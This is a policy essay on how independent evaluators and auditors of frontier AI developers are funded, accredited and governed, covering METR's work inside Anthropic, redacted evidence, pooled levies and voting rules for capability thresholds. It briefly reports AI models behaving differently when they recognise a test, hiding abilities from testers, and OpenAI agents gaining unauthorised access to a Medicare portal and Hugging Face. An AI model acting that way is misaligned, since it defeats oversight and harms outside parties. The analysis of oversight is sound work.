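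Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better, but neither existed yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture meets part of this standard fairly easily. Its annual revenue is around $70 billion, so even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3% of revenue each year. But the evaluation team could depend heavily on that money, and the rest of Accenture relies on Anthropic's software for some of its work.

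Anthropic has also given six people from the non-profit METR equipment, office space and access to its internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. There are good reasons to hide some details, such as how to get around a safeguard. But a reader can't easily judge a conclusion if the company has removed the evidence for it.

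The legal scholar Evelyn Aswad asks whether one such arrangement, Anthropic's, will create meaningful oversight in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), an article for the law and policy site Just Security.

The blogger SE Gyges is certain that METR can't act as an effective check on Anthropic (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

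The complaint about social ties is fair, but it would apply to many of the people who know enough to do the work. An accounting firm can replace an auditor who is friends with a client's finance director, because thousands of others could do the job. Far fewer people can tell whether an AI model is hiding its abilities from testers. METR's willingness to disclose these ties helps, but an evaluator with fewer friends at Anthropic could usefully check its conclusions.

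Gyges's point about Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is stronger, and it would apply even if METR never took Anthropic's money. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. An evaluator with secure funding can still have nothing to evaluate, so a good contract would guarantee access for a fixed period as well as payment.

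### The calls for accreditation

Two executives at audit firms have called for rules on who may do this work. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might help design a developer's safety controls and then audit them, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of its report.

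Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. She also wants the requirements to be affordable for smaller developers.

Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes a related argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He wants rules for auditors like himself, partly so that careless auditors can't undercut careful ones. He also has a commercial interest. A-LIGN's *AI Governance* advertises its certification of companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and Z/Yen's *Patrick Sullivan On The Certifier’s View Of AI Standards And Regulation* introduces him as a member of an ISO committee.

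Both firms could gain customers if developers had to use accredited auditors, and strict entry rules could keep out newer competitors. But Sullivan's worry about undercutting is well founded. In Gujarat, competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements.

Gujarat also shows the limits of accreditation. Its auditors were already certified and able to measure pollution accurately, but they were better off filing false reports, and they did. Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but competent ones will still have a reason to please the client who hires them.

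Industry funding could also bias accreditation. SAFA reportedly plans to set the qualifications for AI auditors, and unless its founders find other funding, the same developers may pay both the auditors and the body that decides who qualifies. A weak auditor would then need approval only from organizations with a reason to favor it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

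### The case for taking developers' money

Defenders of industry funding can reply that there is often no other money. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune (2026). That is small compared with the $1 billion Anthropic alone expects to invest over five years. The Frontier Model Forum's revenue has also been only a few million dollars a year. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* calls the money spent on overseeing AI a "rounding error" beside the tens of billions spent on building it.

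Industry money can also buy expertise. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that has recommended more federal support for independent audits, cites Anthropic's comment that most people with experience attacking AI models to find their weaknesses work inside private labs. An August 2026 Fortune article also says that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, but that METR, big audit firms and others already have much of what independent checks need. An auditor that can't match developers' salaries will struggle to recruit their staff.

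The strongest part of the defence is about access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some of the worst dangers. The developer may already have used the model internally for months, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. An evaluator also needs to see whether the company's monitoring covers all its uses of the model and what staff do when something goes wrong. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has been preparing to do such work itself, but an outsider could hardly check these things without the developer's cooperation.

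This is a good reason to let developers pay for audits, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the auditor. Manufacturers paid Underwriters Laboratories the same fee whether they passed or failed. Developers could similarly pay for audits while someone else chose the auditor, set the fee and decided whether to renew the contract.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it mainly prevents | Main weakness |
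|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | A company punishing a body by cutting its funding | Only a law can make every developer pay |
| Random assignment | A developer choosing a friendly auditor or rewarding a good verdict | Few auditors are qualified |
| Endowment | Dependence on yearly donations | Very expensive, and donors may choose the first leaders |
| Multi-year commitments | Sudden withdrawal | Pressure returns when they are due for renewal |
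| Ban on developer money | Direct financial pressure from developers | Less money, and other donors have interests too |
| Published contracts | Hidden conflicts of interest | Readers may not know how much to discount a verdict |

A pooled levy does the most to protect a convener, because no single company can reduce the convener's budget. The accounting board's levy needed an act of Congress, but SAFA could require one in its membership agreement. If six developers each paid $20 million a year, the pool would provide $120 million a year for tests and audits, but only while all six stayed members.

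The pool's manager would also need to be independent of the companies. According to a proposal for such a fund published in Tech Policy Press, independent management can ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. The non-profit Meridian Institute initially managed the AI Safety Fund, for example. Under the proposal, industry, universities and non-profits would also help decide who qualifies as an assessor, which would be better than leaving the decision to the funders.

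Random assignment of auditors is the most direct answer to the problem in Gujarat, and it doesn't need a law if developers agree to it. It would be harder in AI because evaluators specialise, and a cybersecurity expert can't usefully test a model's knowledge of biological viruses. The convener could keep a separate list of auditors for each kind of danger, remove anyone with a conflict of interest and draw from the rest. But if only two teams can do biological tests and one of them also advises the developer, only one team is left to choose. Developers may also reasonably object to giving a randomly chosen auditor access to their most valuable secrets, so auditors would need to pass security checks before joining a list.

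A convener could also copy the repeat measurements by having a second team rerun a random fifth of the tests. But this only works for tests on which two competent teams should get similar results. Pollution readings had a clear legal limit, while Cotra points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could easily confirm or refute. If auditors earned more for agreeing with a second team on a question of judgement, such as whether a model is trying to deceive people, they might give the answer they expected from the other team.

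An endowment would give a body more freedom than a yearly levy, but it would have to be very large. A fund of $1 billion that spent 4% a year would provide $40 million, enough for about 40 engineers at Thomas's estimate of their pay, with nothing left for computing power. Multi-year commitments are much cheaper to start. They work best if they end in different years, so that the body never has to renew all its funding at once, perhaps just after failing an important model.

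A ban on developer money may only change who has influence. AVERI's funders include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance tied to audits, and current and former employees of AI companies, though not executives. Another is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. These ties don't mean that AVERI is biased, but a ban that covered only developers' own money would allow all of this funding.

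The easiest remedy to adopt is publishing audit contracts. Developers could disclose an auditor's fee, the risks it agreed to examine, its other business with the developer, and who can end the contract or redact the report. But disclosure has limits. In an experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. A bank reading an AI audit could make the same mistake, even if the first page stated who paid for it.

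## Which structures fit frontier AI, and for which practices

Gujarat's audit system would be hard to copy in frontier AI. Frontier AI also differs from most of the older industries: it has very few developers, much of the evidence is secret, the technology changes within months, accidents can hurt people who never used a model, and an American convener can't bind rival developers in China. The older bodies' rules on voting and appeals carry over fairly well, but their methods of checking and punishing members carry over less well.

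### Few developers

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies on severe AI risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only twelve companies that have published one, and only six signed the White House accord.

A group this small can meet around one table, but each company has a lot of power over the convener and over anyone who evaluates its models. METR, which ran a pilot assessment with four companies in early 2026, acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the pilot's design. For example, it offered a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without publicity. METR did not ask the companies to approve the public report, and sent them a draft a week before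 publication only to notify them. Still, an accounting firm with hundreds of clients risks much less by offending one of them than an evaluator that works with four.

### Secret evidence

METR's next big assessment showed that an outsider can learn a lot inside a developer but may be able to publish little of it. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

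Readers can't check most of the reasons for this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

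*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the redacted material was commercially sensitive.

The secrecy affected a dispute over a safety threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa writes that in the private version, the company considered it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might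 already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review was published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

This is good evidence for giving outsiders access, because METR could compare the private report with the public one. It is also evidence against letting a company-run body judge such questions. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could show one electricity company's ratings to the others because the companies mostly didn't compete. Anthropic's evidence, however, is secret because rivals could use it, and two of those rivals are SAFA's other founders.

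Independent evaluators also have security problems. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had earlier that year stolen one of its keys for using public AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests planning for several levels of secrecy from the start. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and the most dangerous details would be classified.

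### Rapid change

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it at least four times by February 2026. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in the next sixteen months. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The five company frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues compared all dated from 2025, and some were out of date within a year.

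Even a company that revises its safety policy often can take a long time over one revision. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic began pushing for the third major version of its policy in February 2025, a year before it appeared. In comments quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he called the process "very long and effortful" and rejected the idea that the company could revise its commitments whenever it liked. He wanted to keep some friction in the process, but less than before. A company-run convener would need several developers to go through a similar process together, so it might be slower than its supporters expect.

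Newer frameworks aren't necessarily stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five developers' updated frameworks were fuller but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

Lawmakers have the same problem with timing. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law, explains that acting too early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A private convener could handle this by putting an expiry date on anything that depends on current models. A threshold might lapse after six months unless the convener renewed it, while the duty to have a threshold, test against it and explain the result could stay the same for years.

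### Harm to outsiders

The insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories paid when a building burned down, so they wanted accurate tests. But the people an AI model harms may have no contract with its developer or influence over that developer. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for Australian Medicare statistics in June 2026. 李 recounts that a group of OpenAI agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test.

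Chemical and nuclear accidents hurt outsiders too, but governments eventually gave those outsiders some protection. Australia is now trying to do the same for AI. In November it announced mandatory duties for frontier developers, with a law expected in early 2027 that would create a regulator and require incident reports and independent evaluations.

A private convener can't compensate victims, but it can let them take part. It could accept incident reports from anyone, not only its members, and give some votes to operators of hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. Otherwise, the developer responsible for an incident may be the only participant who knows about it.

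### Competition from China

Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, was one of the sixteen companies at Seoul, but METR's list of twelve published policies includes no Chinese company. Developers can therefore argue that American rules would slow them down while Chinese companies carried on.

The argument from Chinese competition is stronger against some practices than others. It is a poor reason to refuse a common incident-reporting form, but a better one to oppose a three-month delay for every new model.

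The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that a trusted safety mark would also help American companies sell models abroad against cheaper alternatives, as long as buyers didn't see it as the industry approving itself. It recommends reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the beginning. China already takes part in ISO and IEC, so work on shared terms and test methods could at least start there.

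### One threshold in four bodies

An invented example shows how the choice of convener can change the result. Six developers use the same test, scored from 0 to 100, to measure how much a model helps with dangerous biological work. A proposed rule would require extra safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more, including blocking dangerous answers and monitoring users for misuse.

| Developer | Latest model's score | Threshold the developer wants |
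|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 50 |
| B | 63 | 50 |
| C | 58 | 50 |
| D | 57 | 70, but would accept 60 |
| E | 55 | 70 |
| F, which publishes its models' weights | 52 | 80 |

In a company-run body that needs two-thirds of the votes, the proposed threshold of 50 fails because only A, B and C, three of the six members, support it. D then offers a compromise of 60, which passes by four votes to two. At 60 the rule covers only models from A and B, which wanted safeguards anyway, so for the moment it changes nothing. If E and F resigned, the stricter threshold of 50 would pass by three votes to one, but it would no longer cover E's and F's models.

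Developers have no vote in an ISO/IEC ballot. Suppose 25 participating countries vote for the threshold of 50 and 11 vote against, while eight other countries all vote for it. The threshold passes with 69% support among participating countries and exactly a quarter of all votes against. One more country voting against would have blocked it. The ordinary periods for comments and votes take 38 weeks, and if scores rise by two points a month, F's newest model will score about 70 by then.

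A three-chamber body gives a third of the votes each to developers, customers and public-interest groups, as the Forest Stewardship Council does with its own chambers. Half of the developers, 60% of the customers and 90% of the public-interest groups support the proposal. Total support is exactly two-thirds, which is just enough to pass if the body counts only the total. If it also requires a majority in every chamber, the proposal fails, because only three of the six developers support it. D, E and F could then block it, as they could in the company-run body.

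Finally, nine independent specialists examine confidential results from A, B, C and D. E and F refuse to share theirs. After six weeks, the panel votes seven to two for 50, and no developer can block the decision.

| Body | Result at 50 | Who could block it | Who sees the confidential results | What E and F can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run body | Fails | Any three developers | Rivals, if a developer agrees to share | Resign |
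| ISO/IEC ballot | Passes | One more country, in this vote | Probably no one outside the developer | Decline to adopt the standard |
| Three chambers | Depends on the rule | Three developers, if every chamber needs a majority | A few members, if they sign confidentiality agreements | Resign |
| Expert panel | Passes | Five of the nine experts | The panel | Withhold results and ignore the panel |

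The panel is best suited to judge the evidence, but it has the least power over the two developers that object. The developers could give it more power by agreeing before the test, while nobody knows the scores, to adopt its threshold or, within 30 days, publish their reasons for refusing. E might accept this if a large customer asked for it. F may be harder to persuade, because it can't monitor copies of its model.

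### Matching structures to practices

| Practice | Best fit | Main reason | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and measurements | ISO and IEC for terms, and an engineering consortium such as MLCommons for tests | Terms change slowly and need Chinese participation, while tests need frequent updates | A company-run body, which has the newest models to try tests on |
| Incident reporting | A company-run body, with copies of serious reports going to government | Companies know what happened, and a common form costs them little | A mixed coalition, which victims might trust more |
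| Capability thresholds | An independent expert panel with access guaranteed by contract | It can examine secret results without passing them to competitors | A company-run body, whose members might be more willing to comply |
| Auditor accreditation | An established accreditation body, advised by AI specialists | The companies under audit don't decide who qualifies | SAFA, which would know more about the skills auditors need |
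| Limits on the pace of development | A government, advised by independent experts | Private limits are legally risky, and companies outside the agreement could ignore them | Each company setting its own limit and letting outsiders check it |

A company-run body could be useful soonest in incident reporting, partly because there are already rules to build on. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and *Trust but Verify* notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. SAFA could write one form that satisfied all three states, then add near misses, which companies might otherwise keep to themselves. But if SAFA let members report only to each other, a mixed coalition would be a better choice for the work.

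The choice between a company-run body and a panel is closer for thresholds. A company is more likely to keep a rule it voted for, and a panel without access to the models would have to guess what they can do. But the companies' main advantage is their evidence, which they can show a panel without having a vote. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends putting several years of funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, into the same agreement, so that a developer can't quietly withdraw either. Without such an agreement, a company-run body would probably be the better choice, because it would at least know what its members' models could do.

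The ANSI National Accreditation Board has an advantage in accrediting AI auditors because it already accredits firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. But checking a company's paperwork is quite different from finding out whether its model hides dangerous abilities, so the board would need specialists to set the examinations for auditors who test models. These specialists could come from universities and from evaluators like METR, as long as nobody helped to accredit their own employer.

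Limits on the pace of development would be difficult even for a government to enforce, because nobody can yet measure the pace well. METR's main statistical estimate was that Anthropic's test scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If a rule allowed no more than 1.5 times the old pace, Anthropic and its critics could cite the same study for opposite conclusions about whether the company had complied.

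A limit on computing power would be easier to check but might miss the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and thought AI's help with research probably explained most of it. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, CAISI could limit what goes into developing a model instead of the growth of its capabilities, as Hashim and colleagues describe. That flexibility is sensible while the measurements are this poor. The strongest private alternative, in which each company sets its own limit, avoids most of the competition-law problem but leaves a careful company at a disadvantage.

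### Splitting the work

Different structures suit different practices, so one organisation needn't do everything. A panel could draft thresholds, an accreditation body could approve auditors, and a third body could hear appeals. Nobody would then judge a complaint about their own rule. T. R. Hardin had a similar conflict of interest when he helped write a question about boilers and then answered it himself.

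Others have proposed splits for different reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes separate funding sources. Only donors outside the industry would pay for defining "safe", while developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations, combining, for example, the security expertise of the research organisation RAND with the civil rights expertise of the Center for Democracy and Technology. According to the article, industry can supply most of the money and staff, but not a neutral convener.

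An article in Lawfare suggests splitting CAISI so that a new supervisor would test models before release, separately from other functions such as standards. The Cato Institute adds a legal reason for separation, since writing rules, auditing, investigating and punishing raise different constitutional problems. If these functions were separate, a court that objected to how one body punished companies might leave the drafting and accreditation in place.

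The main drawback is delay. Suppose drafting a new biological test takes eight weeks, accrediting auditors to use it takes six, and an appeal takes another six. Done one after another, these steps take 20 weeks, but Hassabis wanted new tests about every 13 weeks. The accreditation body could avoid most of its share of the delay by approving auditors for biological testing in general rather than for each new version of a test.

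Appeals needn't delay a release either, at least where the rule requires safeguards rather than banning the model. A developer that thought its score was wrong could release the model with the safeguards on and remove them if it won the appeal. This would be harder for F, which can't change copies people have already downloaded, so it would have to wait for the result before publishing the weights.

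Splitting the work also spreads the few experts across more organisations and gives more people access to secrets that spies want to steal. The appeals body could be small and meet only to hear cases, but its members would need to understand the evidence. It would also need the power to set a temporary threshold. If it could only cancel the panel's decision and send it back, as the Internet Architecture Board does, each successful appeal could leave developers without a rule for another eight weeks.
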